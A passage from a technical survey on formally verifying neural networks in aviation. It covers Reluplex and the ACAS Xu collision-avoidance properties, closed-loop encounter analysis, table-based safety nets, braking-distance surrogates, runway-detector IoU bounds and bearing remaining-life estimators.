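1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. This makes y too low, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. The two neurons' outputs must add up to y, so it raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts an output of 0.5, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
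4. The first neuron's input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as ReLU requires.

All the values now agree, so x = 0.5 answers the question. Reluplex didn't have to split any neurons here, which would have meant considering the positive and negative cases separately. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times, and splitting about 10% of the neurons often settled the signs of all the others.

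In a trial with eight simple queries and a four-hour limit, no general-purpose solver solved more than three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Checking the ten properties took much longer. Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network on average, property 5 took over five hours for its single network, and property 6 took 50 hours. Property 7 and four of the 45 queries for property 1 timed out.

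Reluplex disproved property 8 after 11 hours by finding an input for which the network's advice broke the rule and differed from the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Property 2 also failed, on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. It requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged the failures acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. This judgement faults the requirement rather than the networks. It may well be right, but they made it only after seeing the result, so an authority would want an independent justification for it.

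The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It measures and corrects the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness.

They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they translated a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three terms to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one neuron is enough to evaluate a clause:

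1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause has the value 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up the values of n clauses can output n only if all the clauses can be true at once. Additional neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

A verifier that settled every query in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, proving that P = NP. This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network, such as one of the ACAS Xu networks, can be much easier to verify.

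### The same properties in 2026

Current tools settle these properties within minutes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in this annual contest, within a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. The queries include property 7 and the four cases of property 1 that Reluplex could not settle.

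Some of the improvement comes from better hardware, since these tools ran on servers with graphics processors. The methods have also changed. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN combine computed bounds with branch and bound, and PyRAT can split the input ranges because there are only five inputs.

Some of the 47 failures may not be faults. The contest checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, although the original definitions of properties 2, 3 and 4 exclude some networks, so 15 of the 186 queries test for behaviour that Katz and colleagues never required.

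### From single advisories to whole encounters

Each property concerns one advisory at one moment. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they meet in less than a second, and a strong turn in that time moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. In property 5, the aircraft are already less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, which counts as a near mid-air collision. The proofs show that the networks give sensible advice in these situations, but the advice comes too late to keep the aircraft apart.

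Closed-loop verification analyzes the networks and the aircraft's motion together to check whether any starting situation leads to a collision. Each advisory changes the ownship's path, which changes the networks' inputs a second later and possibly the next advisory.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, worked forwards from the moment when the ownship detects an intruder 8,000 feet away. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 cells and analysed each one second by second:

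1. A simulation with guaranteed error bounds encloses all the positions the aircraft can occupy during that second.
2. Interval arithmetic converts the positions at the start of the second into ranges for the network's inputs.
3. ReluVal, a tool that uses abstract interpretation, bounds the network's scores. Any advisory that could have the lowest score remains possible.
4. The analysis follows each possible advisory into the next second, and merges similar cases to limit their number.

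If the enclosed positions never come within 500 feet of the ownship before the intruder leaves detection range, every encounter that starts in that cell is safe. When a proof failed, Clavière and colleagues split the cell into eight and tried again, up to twice.

The analysis took about 12 days and proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The rest are unresolved, because the analysis over-approximates the aircraft's paths. Coverage was lowest, at about 75%, for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an unproved state.

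Their proof assumes that both aircraft are at the same altitude, that the ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and that the intruder flies straight. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, allowed the full range of speeds and worked backwards from collisions. They first modified the system to round the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds to fixed steps before running a network. All states that round to the same values then get the same advisory, so running the network once covers them all, and no abstract interpretation of the network is needed.

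Bak and Tran started from each group of possible collision states and calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory. They kept only the states in which the network would have given that advisory, then went back another second. If a chain of states reaches a point where the intruder is more than 60,760 feet away, beyond the system's range, a normal encounter can end in a collision. If every chain runs out of possible earlier states before that point, the rounded system is safe.

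Attempts to prove safety usually turned up a collision in less than a minute. The collisions also occurred in replays of the encounters on the original networks without rounding. They occurred even under favourable assumptions, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight and an ownship that follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

In one encounter, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is moving away from the intruder's path. The system orders a turn that takes the ownship back into that path. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 on 42 networks did not rule out either failure.

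Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, in about 32 minutes. The system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and aircraft using the original networks also collided at 964.1. The proof applies only to the system with rounding, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft. Both the proof and the search check for collisions only once a second, unlike the continuous analysis by Clavière and colleagues.

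To compare the search with testing, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations at the same altitude and another 150 million with changing vertical separation.

| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

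From the simulations alone, an engineer might wrongly conclude that the danger is confined to slow aircraft. The usual measure of success in such tests adds to the problem. It compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, and Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### Safety nets: falling back on the table

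A network could also satisfy all ten properties but disagree with the table in many other situations. A safety net addresses this by keeping part of the table on board. The system first checks whether the current situation is on a list of exceptions. If it is, the system takes the advisory from the stored part of the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net that Damour and colleagues built in 2021 with abstract interpretation. For aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, Damour's team divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly computed which advisories the network could give in each box, and two complete solvers, one of them Reluplex, checked the boxes DeepPoly couldn't decide. Any box where the network wasn't proved to agree with the table went on the list. The network and the table agreed on about 95% of cases, and the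 lists took up at most 162 kB.

This design works well with an incomplete verifier because an "unknown" result only adds an entry to the list, rather than leaving a gap in the safety argument as it would elsewhere. Looser bounds use more memory but don't weaken the guarantee.

In a study published in August 2026, Christensen and colleagues replaced the boxes with single points. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. They ran each network at every point in the table's grid and stored every point where it gave the wrong advisory. They also trained the networks on the whole grid. Training on the test points would normally invalidate a test, but here the aim is to memorise a known table, and no unseen data remain.

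In a comparison of network sizes and activation functions, networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best, and ReLU gave fewer errors than two newer functions. Training the networks only to pick the winning advisory, rather than to reproduce all the scores, also helped.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
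| Points where the network is right (average) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems would fit on current onboard computers and took less than a tenth of a millisecond per advisory on a desktop processor. Christensen and colleagues compare the systems' memory totals with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points in all and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets that replace it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list.

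Compression matters more at full scale. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full problem has about 1.2 billion states for each network, so storing even one byte per state would take about 1.2 GB. They expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger than theirs but do not estimate its size. The study therefore demonstrates the method without showing that a certified ACAS Xu would fit in the available memory.

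The guarantee is also narrower than the one from 2021, whose boxes covered continuous regions. The new safety nets are guaranteed to match the table only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point, while the original system interpolates between the table's scores, so the two can give different advice between points. HCAS has 41 grid values for each angle, 9° apart if evenly spaced.

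Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point meets several of EASA's objectives, including LM-10 and IMP-11, which require verification of the trained and onboard models against their requirements. The argument is strong if the requirement is to reproduce the table at its grid points. To apply it to the whole operational design domain (ODD), an applicant would also have to justify rounding the inputs. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table prevents collisions. Showing that still requires closed-loop analysis. Bak and Tran's backward search would suit this task, because a safety net that rounds its inputs behaves like a large table.

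### Why ACAS Xu is unusually favourable

The ACAS Xu and HCAS networks are easier to analyse than most industrial networks. They are small, and a few equations describe how two aircraft move. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and the HCAS networks have three, so verifiers can split the input ranges finely and engineers can list every grid point.

The inputs also have physical meanings and known limits. Property 7 covers the whole input range of one network, which removes the usual gap between the inputs covered by a proof and those the network receives in service. EASA's MLEAP project could define an operational design domain (ODD) for ACAS Xu in terms of the network's inputs, which isn't possible for a network that reads camera images.

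The reference table is the rarest of ACAS Xu's advantages, because it gives engineers a correction to store for every error. A safety net needs these corrections, so the method only works for networks that imitate an existing table or calculation.

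## Landing aids: braking-distance prediction and runway detection

Aircraft makers are studying neural networks for two landing tasks. One network uses a few numbers, such as speed and weight, to predict how much runway the aircraft needs to stop. The other finds the runway in a camera image. Like the ACAS Xu networks, the braking-distance network is a surrogate for an existing calculation, and engineers can sometimes prove its behaviour over the whole input domain. It is hard even to state which images a proof about the runway detector should cover.

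### Why the safe error is one-sided

Urban (2024), in *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software*, attributes about 20% of air transport accidents to aircraft leaving the runway during landing. A warning system can compare the predicted braking distance with the runway available and advise the crew to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). The authorities have already validated Airbus's physics models for this prediction. But Ducoffe (2022), in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, explains that such models usually take too much memory, computing power and time to run on board, which is why there is interest in a surrogate network.

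Suppose 2,000 m of runway remain. If the aircraft needs 1,900 m and the network predicts 2,050 m, the crew go around unnecessarily, which costs time and fuel. If the aircraft needs 2,100 m and the network predicts 1,950 m, the crew land and run off the end. The safety requirement is therefore one-sided. For a network N, a reference f and an input domain D, it is

N(x) ≥ f(x) for all x in D.

Engineers also want the overestimate to be small, since a network that always predicted 10,000 m would meet this requirement but be useless. Ordinary training doesn't favour overestimates over underestimates. In Ducoffe's braking-distance case, a network trained this way underestimated the reference on 55% of test samples, although its mean squared error was only 5.3.

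### Adding a safety margin

The simplest remedy for underestimates is to add a constant to every prediction. Ducoffe and two colleagues ran the trained network on 181,000 calibration samples, found the largest underestimate and raised all predictions by that amount. Underestimates then made up at most about 1 in 100,000 test samples. The mean squared error rose to between 94 and 142, and was lowest when training had accounted for the shift in advance.

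The calibration samples also give a statistical limit on the rate of underestimates. If the true rate is ε, the chance of seeing none in n random samples is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this upper bound to one in a billion with n = 181,000 gives ε ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Ducoffe reports a looser limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴, because engineers choose the shift after seeing the calibration data and the limit has to hold for every shift they might have chosen.

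A limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ allows four underestimates in 10,000 landings. By the simpler formula, lowering it to 10⁻⁷ would take about 200 million runs of the reference model. The limit also applies only to landings that resemble the calibration samples. If the samples cover all runways evenly and an airline mostly uses short, sloping ones, underestimates could be more frequent in its landings. A proof over the whole domain doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

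### A network built to overestimate

*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) obtains such a proof from monotonicity. All else being equal, a faster aircraft never needs less runway, so the reference never decreases as speed rises. Suppose the reference is 1,400 m at 130 knots and 1,600 m at 140 knots. The engineers train the network to predict at least 1,600 m at 130 knots. If the network's output also never decreases with speed, it predicts at least 1,600 m between the two speeds, where the reference is at most 1,600 m.

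The argument works in the same way for several inputs. The engineers divide the domain into cells, each with a lower corner a and an upper corner b, and for every x in the cell

N(x) ≥ N(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x).

Only the middle inequality needs checking, which takes one run of the network per cell, at a. The first inequality holds by design because the network has no negative weights and its activation function never decreases. Gauffriau and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped function. ReLU would also have made the network monotonic, but with non-negative weights it can produce only convex functions, which can't level off after a steep rise.

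The test case for the method was an Airbus simulation with six inputs that was too resource-intensive to run on board. The network had four layers of 64 neurons and about 17,000 parameters, roughly a tenth of the size of the dataset.

| Network | Typical error (root mean square) | Test cases overestimated | Guaranteed over the whole domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
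| Ordinary training, targets raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | No |
| Monotonic, 150,000 evenly spaced cells | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |
| Monotonic, 110,000 cells adapted to the data | 445.7 | Not reported | Yes |

The monotonic network with even cells was barely less accurate than the one with raised targets, and it came with a proof. Most of its error comes from the width of the cells, since the reference differs by 262.7 on average between a cell's two corners. With six inputs, 150,000 cells allow only about seven steps per input. Halving the width of every cell would take 64 times as many cells, or 9.6 million. Gauffriau and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable for their application, in which the aircraft takes an action only when the prediction shows that the action is safe, so an overestimate makes it act less often. The accuracy might be less acceptable to a crew if a 300 m overestimate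 forced them to go around.

### Checking an ordinary network

Engineers can also keep an ordinary network and bound its outputs. In each cell, a monotonic reference f is highest at the upper corner, b. If a verifier computes a lower bound on the network's output that is at least f(b), the network can't underestimate the reference anywhere in the cell. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the cell and tries again, without more runs of the reference model. Ducoffe applied this method to the braking-distance network with Decomon, Airbus's open-source library for linear bounds. The analysis showed that the network was highly conservative, so engineers could reduce its safety margin and prove the result again.

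The activation function limits the choice of verifier. Ducoffe notes that implementations in SCADE, a tool for developing safety-critical software, widely use softsign, x/(1 + |x|). Methods based on linear bounds can handle softsign, but few complete methods can.

Ducoffe treats monotonicity as a second safety property, alongside overestimation, because a network could overestimate braking distance everywhere and still predict 1,900 m at 130 knots and 1,850 m at 135, which would make a faster approach look safer. For a ReLU version of the braking-distance network, an exact optimisation solver completed the monotonicity analysis in under 10 hours on a laptop. The analysis also works for discrete inputs, and gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where the network violates monotonicity.

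### Comparing two landings

Urban uses a toy version of the same problem to show how the choice of abstract domain affects the analysis. The network has six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope), each scaled between −1 and 1, and four hidden layers of three ReLU neurons. It estimates the braking distance and advises landing if it is shorter than a runway length fixed in the last layer.

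One property requires the network to advise landing for every possible input when the runway length is 2,500, presumably in metres. Interval arithmetic can't prove this, because with Urban's published weights it gives an upper bound of about 5,600 on the distance.

Another property requires the advice to stay the same when only the altitude input changes. This property compares pairs of landings, so bounding the output for one region at a time isn't enough to check it. Urban's analysis divides the range of the other five inputs into parts and leaves the altitude free. If the network can give only one piece of advice in a part, the property holds there. Otherwise, the analysis works backwards from each possible piece of advice to the inputs that could produce it, and raises an alarm if the same five values can lead to both pieces of advice.

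The property fails for a runway length of 1,864. With weight, temperature, speed and wind at their maximum and slope at its minimum, the distance computed from the network's weights is 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.15 at the highest, so the advice changes from landing to going around. The runway is only 0.15 too short at the highest altitude, but the property would fail for any length between the two estimates.

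The more precise domains were also faster. When the analysis could divide each input's range into quarters, DeepPoly covered the whole input space in under 3 seconds. The interval domain took between 9 and 65 seconds and covered 77% to 84% of the space, because its loose bounds left more parts to split.

Splitting the input space can also loosen DeepPoly's bounds. DeepPoly bounded one output between −1,362 and 3,886 over the whole space, but between −2,159 and 4,480 over one of the parts produced by several splits. A likely reason is that DeepPoly uses a different lower linear bound for a neuron when the neuron's range changes. The bounds for the whole space remain valid in every part, so a verifier can avoid this loosening by keeping the tighter of the two.

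### Collins's method for bounding the error everywhere

A surrogate can match its reference at all its training points and still be wrong between them. EASA therefore asks applicants, in objective LM-04, for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit a model's error on data it has not seen. Christensen and colleagues report EASA's comment that the usual statistical bounds are often too loose for large networks unless developers have unreasonable amounts of data.

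*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents an alternative that Collins Aerospace developed for networks with few inputs and known input limits. The method divides the input space into regions and uses an abstract-interpretation solver to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, the engineers obtain more data and divide the region further, following rules that keep the amount of new data small.

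The braking-distance figures above show why new data can help. Suppose that for speeds from 130 to 140 knots, the network's output lies between 1,450 and 1,620 m and the monotonic reference lies between 1,400 and 1,600 m. The error could be as large as 220 m, which exceeds a 150 m threshold. The engineers then run the reference at 135 knots and get 1,495 m.

| Speed | Reference | Network | Largest possible error |
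|---|---|---|---|
| 130 to 135 knots | 1,400 to 1,495 m | 1,450 to 1,530 m | 130 m |
| 135 to 140 knots | 1,495 to 1,600 m | 1,530 to 1,620 m | 125 m |

Both halves now meet the threshold. The calculation still relies on knowing how the reference behaves between data points, because no finite amount of data would bound the error without monotonicity or some other limit on how fast the reference can change. Collins demonstrated its method by verifying a network that performs an avionics function.

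The region being verified can also include landings that can't happen, and a proof may fail because of them. For example, if heavy aircraft never approach at the lowest speeds, a box that covers the full range of both weight and speed still includes that combination. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu, another Collins engineer, proposes describing the operational design domain (ODD) by a convex hull, the smallest convex shape around a set of points. Current verifiers can use such shapes directly.

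### Describing weather and camera movement

In a typical vision-based landing system, one network draws a box around the runway and a second finds the runway's four corners within the cropped image. The system then calculates the aircraft's position from these corners. Each input is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, which has no fixed connection with anything on the ground.

The usual robustness region lets every pixel change independently by up to ε, which suits electronic noise but not weather. As a simple model of fog, suppose half of each pixel's value comes from the scene and half from a uniform grey of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A dark pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.5, so the region needs an ε of at least 0.3 to include the foggy image. With that ε, any pixel in a mid-grey field can be as dark as 0.2 or as light as 0.8, so the region also contains images with a second runway drawn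 on the field, and no detector could be right about every image in it.

If camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a white marking can jump from 0.2 to 0.9, although a person would hardly notice the shift. The runway also moves within the image, so the correct answer changes. Glare can turn part of the image completely white, removing information the network needs.

For brightness, there is a more accurate description. If α is the change in brightness, the disturbed image is

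x = x₀ + α, with the same α for every pixel.

The verifier adds a layer in front of the network to turn the single number α into an image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 input values, but this region has only one dimension. Suppose a neuron detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour, and α can be up to 0.01 in either direction. Both pixels shift by the same amount, so the neuron's value stays the same. If the pixels could change independently, the neuron's value could vary by 0.02 in either direction. Linear bounds and zonotopes preserve this cancellation, but intervals don't.

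Contrast works similarly, with one factor multiplying every pixel. The simple fog model above does too, if the share of grey is the variable. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so an accurate model would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, consider brightness changes a huge simplification of reality and propose a way to cover blur. They give each pixel an interval from the lowest to the highest value among its neighbours, which is narrow in uniform areas and wide at edges. The interval contains the result of any blur that averages those neighbours, but sharpening can produce values outside it. The intervals are again independent, so they also allow many images that no blur could produce. They tested the method only on small standard images of handwritten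 digits and everyday objects.

According to Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), a central challenge in verifying vision-based landing is the lack of a mathematical model linking the aircraft's position to the camera image.

### Bounding the overlap of two boxes

A runway detector outputs a box, which engineers usually score by intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1. Boxes with areas of 6 and 9 that share an area of 1 have an IoU of 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14.

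Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, aim to prove that the IoU stays at or above 0.5 for every image in a region. A standard verifier first bounds the predicted box's left, bottom, right and top edges. Their tool, IBP IoU, then uses these four intervals to bound the IoU.

Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions, and the verifier can show only that each predicted edge lies within 1 of the true edge. The predicted left and bottom edges then lie between −1 and 1, and the right and top edges between 9 and 11.

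Ordinary interval arithmetic bounds each part of the formula separately:

1. The shared area is between 8 × 8 = 64 and 10 × 10 = 100.
2. The predicted box's area is between 8 × 8 = 64 and 12 × 12 = 144.
3. The total area covered is therefore at most 100 + 144 − 64 = 180.
4. The IoU is at least 64/180, or about 0.36.

This bound is too low to prove the property because it combines the shared area of the smallest box with the total area of the largest, and no single box has both.

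Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the IoU never rises when one edge moves away from its true position and the others stay still. The lowest IoU must therefore occur with every edge at one end of its interval, which leaves at most 16 boxes to check. In the example, the smallest box gives an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, the largest gives 100/144 ≈ 0.69, and the other 14 give values between 0.66 and 0.70. The exact minimum is 0.64, which proves the property.

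The same example shows a weakness in the requirement, because the smallest box scores 0.64 but cuts off all four corners of the true box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible runway corners. It therefore also requires the predicted box to contain the whole true box.

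Like the braking-distance condition, this one is one-sided and can be met by adding a margin. If the system enlarges every predicted box by 1 on each side, the left edge lies between −2 and 0 and the right edge between 10 and 12, and similarly for the bottom and top. Every possible box then contains the true one. The largest measures 14 by 14, so the IoU is at least 100/196, or about 0.51, and both conditions hold. Conformal prediction, the statistical method in the 2025 paper, sets such margins from errors on calibration images. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to images like those, as with Ducoffe's shifted predictions.

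### Results on runway images

Cohen and colleagues used images from LARD (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset made mainly of synthetic aerial views, with some labelled footage of real landings. They chose 40 synthetic images of one airport, Reykjavík, in clear weather and at distances of 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles. The detector had three convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its published layer sizes imply about 17 million weights, nearly all in one layer.

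The table shows the share of predicted boxes proven to have an IoU of at least 0.5. Both columns use CROWN for the box edges, so they differ only in the IoU calculation.

| Disturbance | Size | Interval arithmetic | Exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
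| | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
| | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The exact IoU calculation makes a large difference and adds negligible time, since bounding the box edges takes far longer. When Cohen and colleagues also used interval arithmetic for the network, they couldn't prove any box stable. The proofs hold for brightness changes about ten times as large as the independent noise they can handle, even though a brightness change affects every pixel.

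These disturbances are tiny. If brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. The largest noise in the table is then a fifth of one level, and the largest brightness change is two levels, far less than the difference between a sunny and a cloudy approach.

Results were worse when the runway was far away. For one distant image and a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU was only 0.34. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability in the network, but a low guaranteed value doesn't show that any disturbed image scores that badly. Distant runways also appear smaller, so the same pixel error lowers their IoU more. If every edge moves inwards by one pixel, the IoU falls to 0.64 for a square box 10 pixels wide but only to 0.87 for one 30 pixels wide. Cohen and colleagues leave open the distance at which the detector should have to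 be stable and the threshold it should meet.

The rest of the landing system is even more fragile. Another group had verified a network for the second stage, which finds the corners. Cohen and colleagues compared the disturbances at which all tested images passed in each stage. For noise, these were 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the first stage and 10⁻⁸ in the second, so they took 10⁻⁸ as the limit for the whole system. This limit may be optimistic, because when the first network's box moves, the second network receives a different crop of the image, and a proof about small pixel changes in the original crop doesn't cover this.

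Their detector also predicts only one box. Widely used detectors such as YOLO propose many boxes and then discard duplicates, a step that Cohen and colleagues left for future work.

More recent datasets include variation that none of these formulas describe. *LARD 2.0* (2026) covers airports with several runways and combines images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and flight simulators. Developers can use it to test whether a detector works on images from different sources. Such tests don't prove robustness, but the differences between image sources are probably closer to what an aircraft encounters in service than a uniform change of two brightness levels.

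### Input dimension and specification

Runway images have many inputs, and it is hard to state a region of them to verify. A third Airbus case has only the first difficulty. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a surrogate that predicts stresses in an aircraft's structure from the loads on it, for use in planning maintenance. It has 216 inputs, 81 outputs and two hidden layers, with 165 neurons. Engineers can easily state a region, here changes of up to 5%, because each input is a physical quantity. But there are too many inputs to cover the domain by splitting it.

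Ducoffe's team instead checked local stability around 1,000 test points. They ran adversarial attacks first, then linear bounds, and finally an exact solver on the few points that remained. About 45% of the points were unstable, and the attacks found all of them. The other two methods proved that the rest were stable. Running the faster methods first saved a lot of time.

Engineers can state the property they want to prove for the stress surrogate, though they can't prove it everywhere, but they often can't even state the property for runway images. The brightness example suggests that the number of pixels is not the main obstacle, because a region with one parameter stays one-dimensional however large the image is, and a verifier can split it finely. If engineers had a reliable formula that turned fog density, sun angle and camera tilt into an image, they could verify a runway detector over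 a few physical quantities, much as they do for braking distance. They would then have to convince an authority that the formula matches the images a real camera produces.

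## Equipment monitoring: bearings, reaction wheels and mooring lines

Networks that monitor equipment take measurements such as vibration, torque or load as input. Engineers can describe errors in these measurements in physical units, which is much harder to do for fog in a runway image. But most of these networks process a series of measurements taken over time, which gives them many inputs. Most of the proofs therefore cover small regions around recorded examples.

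### Estimating the remaining life of a bearing

The remaining useful life of a component is how long it can keep working before it needs repair or replacement. An airline with a reliable estimate can service a bearing when it is worn instead of at fixed intervals. An overestimate is the dangerous error because it leaves a worn bearing in service.

Collins Aerospace built a network that makes this estimate for bearings in airborne equipment. The company and EASA used it as the test case for their joint project ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), whose report appeared in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the estimate is for maintenance on the ground. Ladner and colleagues mention that it might later be used in flight to inform pilots about a component's health.

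In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) suggests two starting points for neural networks in aircraft. One is functions whose failure has only minor effects, for which testing might provide most of the evidence. The other is simple networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, for which formal methods or very dense testing could support even the most critical uses. A bearing estimator for ground maintenance is closer to the first, since it takes too many input values to count as simple.

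The estimator is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters along the series of readings to pick out patterns. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes a public version with three trained networks, test data and property files. The networks differ in their numbers of filters and inputs, and all use ReLU. Müller, Brix and colleagues included this version in the 2022 contest for verifiers (*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, 2022), and it was still in use in 2026.

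### Stability and monotonicity as formulas

An invented estimator with two inputs shows what engineers might want to prove. It reads a bearing's vibration an hour ago, u, and now, v, both in mm/s, and estimates the remaining life in flight hours:

f(u, v) = 500 − 40 × ReLU(v − 2) − 100 × ReLU(v − u)

High vibration and rising vibration both shorten the estimate. For u = 3 and v = 5, the estimate is 500 − 120 − 200 = 180 hours.

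Ladner and colleagues describe in words three kinds of property for the Collins networks. In the formulas below, x is a recorded input, I is the set of readings that may change, and each percentage is relative to the reading's own value.

**Stability** limits the effect of errors in the readings. Ladner and colleagues call this property robustness, while Kirov and Rollini call it stability, which is closer to EASA's usage.

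for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ|xᵢ| for i in I, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

The contest uses values of δ from 5% to 40% and changes between 2 and 16 readings. If both readings in the small example can be wrong by up to 5%, the estimate ranges from 130 hours (when u is 2.85 and v is 5.25) to 230 hours (when u is 3.15 and v is 4.75). The property therefore holds for a tolerance τ of 50 hours.

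**Monotonicity** means that more wear never lengthens the estimated life. For positive readings that grow with wear, it can take the form:

for all x′ with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ (1 + s)xᵢ for i in I, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all other i: f(x′) ≤ f(x)

Here s is between 5% and 20%. With time series, the result depends on which readings change. If v alone rises by 10%, the estimate falls from 180 to 110 hours. If u alone rises by 10%, the estimate increases to 210 hours, because the vibration now seems to have grown less. This is sensible, so it would be wrong to require that raising any single reading shorten the estimate. A requirement that lets both readings rise independently fails too, because it includes the case where only u rises. If both rise by the same 10%, the estimate falls to 140 hours, as it should.

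The formula also compares each changed input only with the recorded one. Suppose a network estimates 500 hours for a recording, 460 when the readings are 5% higher and 480 when the readings are 10% higher. These values satisfy the formula, although the estimate rises from 460 to 480 hours as the readings increase. To rule this out, a verifier has to compare pairs of changed inputs, which requires two copies of the network in one query. The original VNN-LIB language could not express such queries directly, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can.

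**If-then properties** require the estimate to stay within a stated range whenever the inputs are in stated ranges:

for all x with aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i: L ≤ f(x) ≤ U

In the example, if both readings are between 2 and 3 mm/s, the estimate is between 360 and 500 hours. These properties don't depend on a recorded input, and wider ranges make them harder to prove.

### Checking the properties at test points

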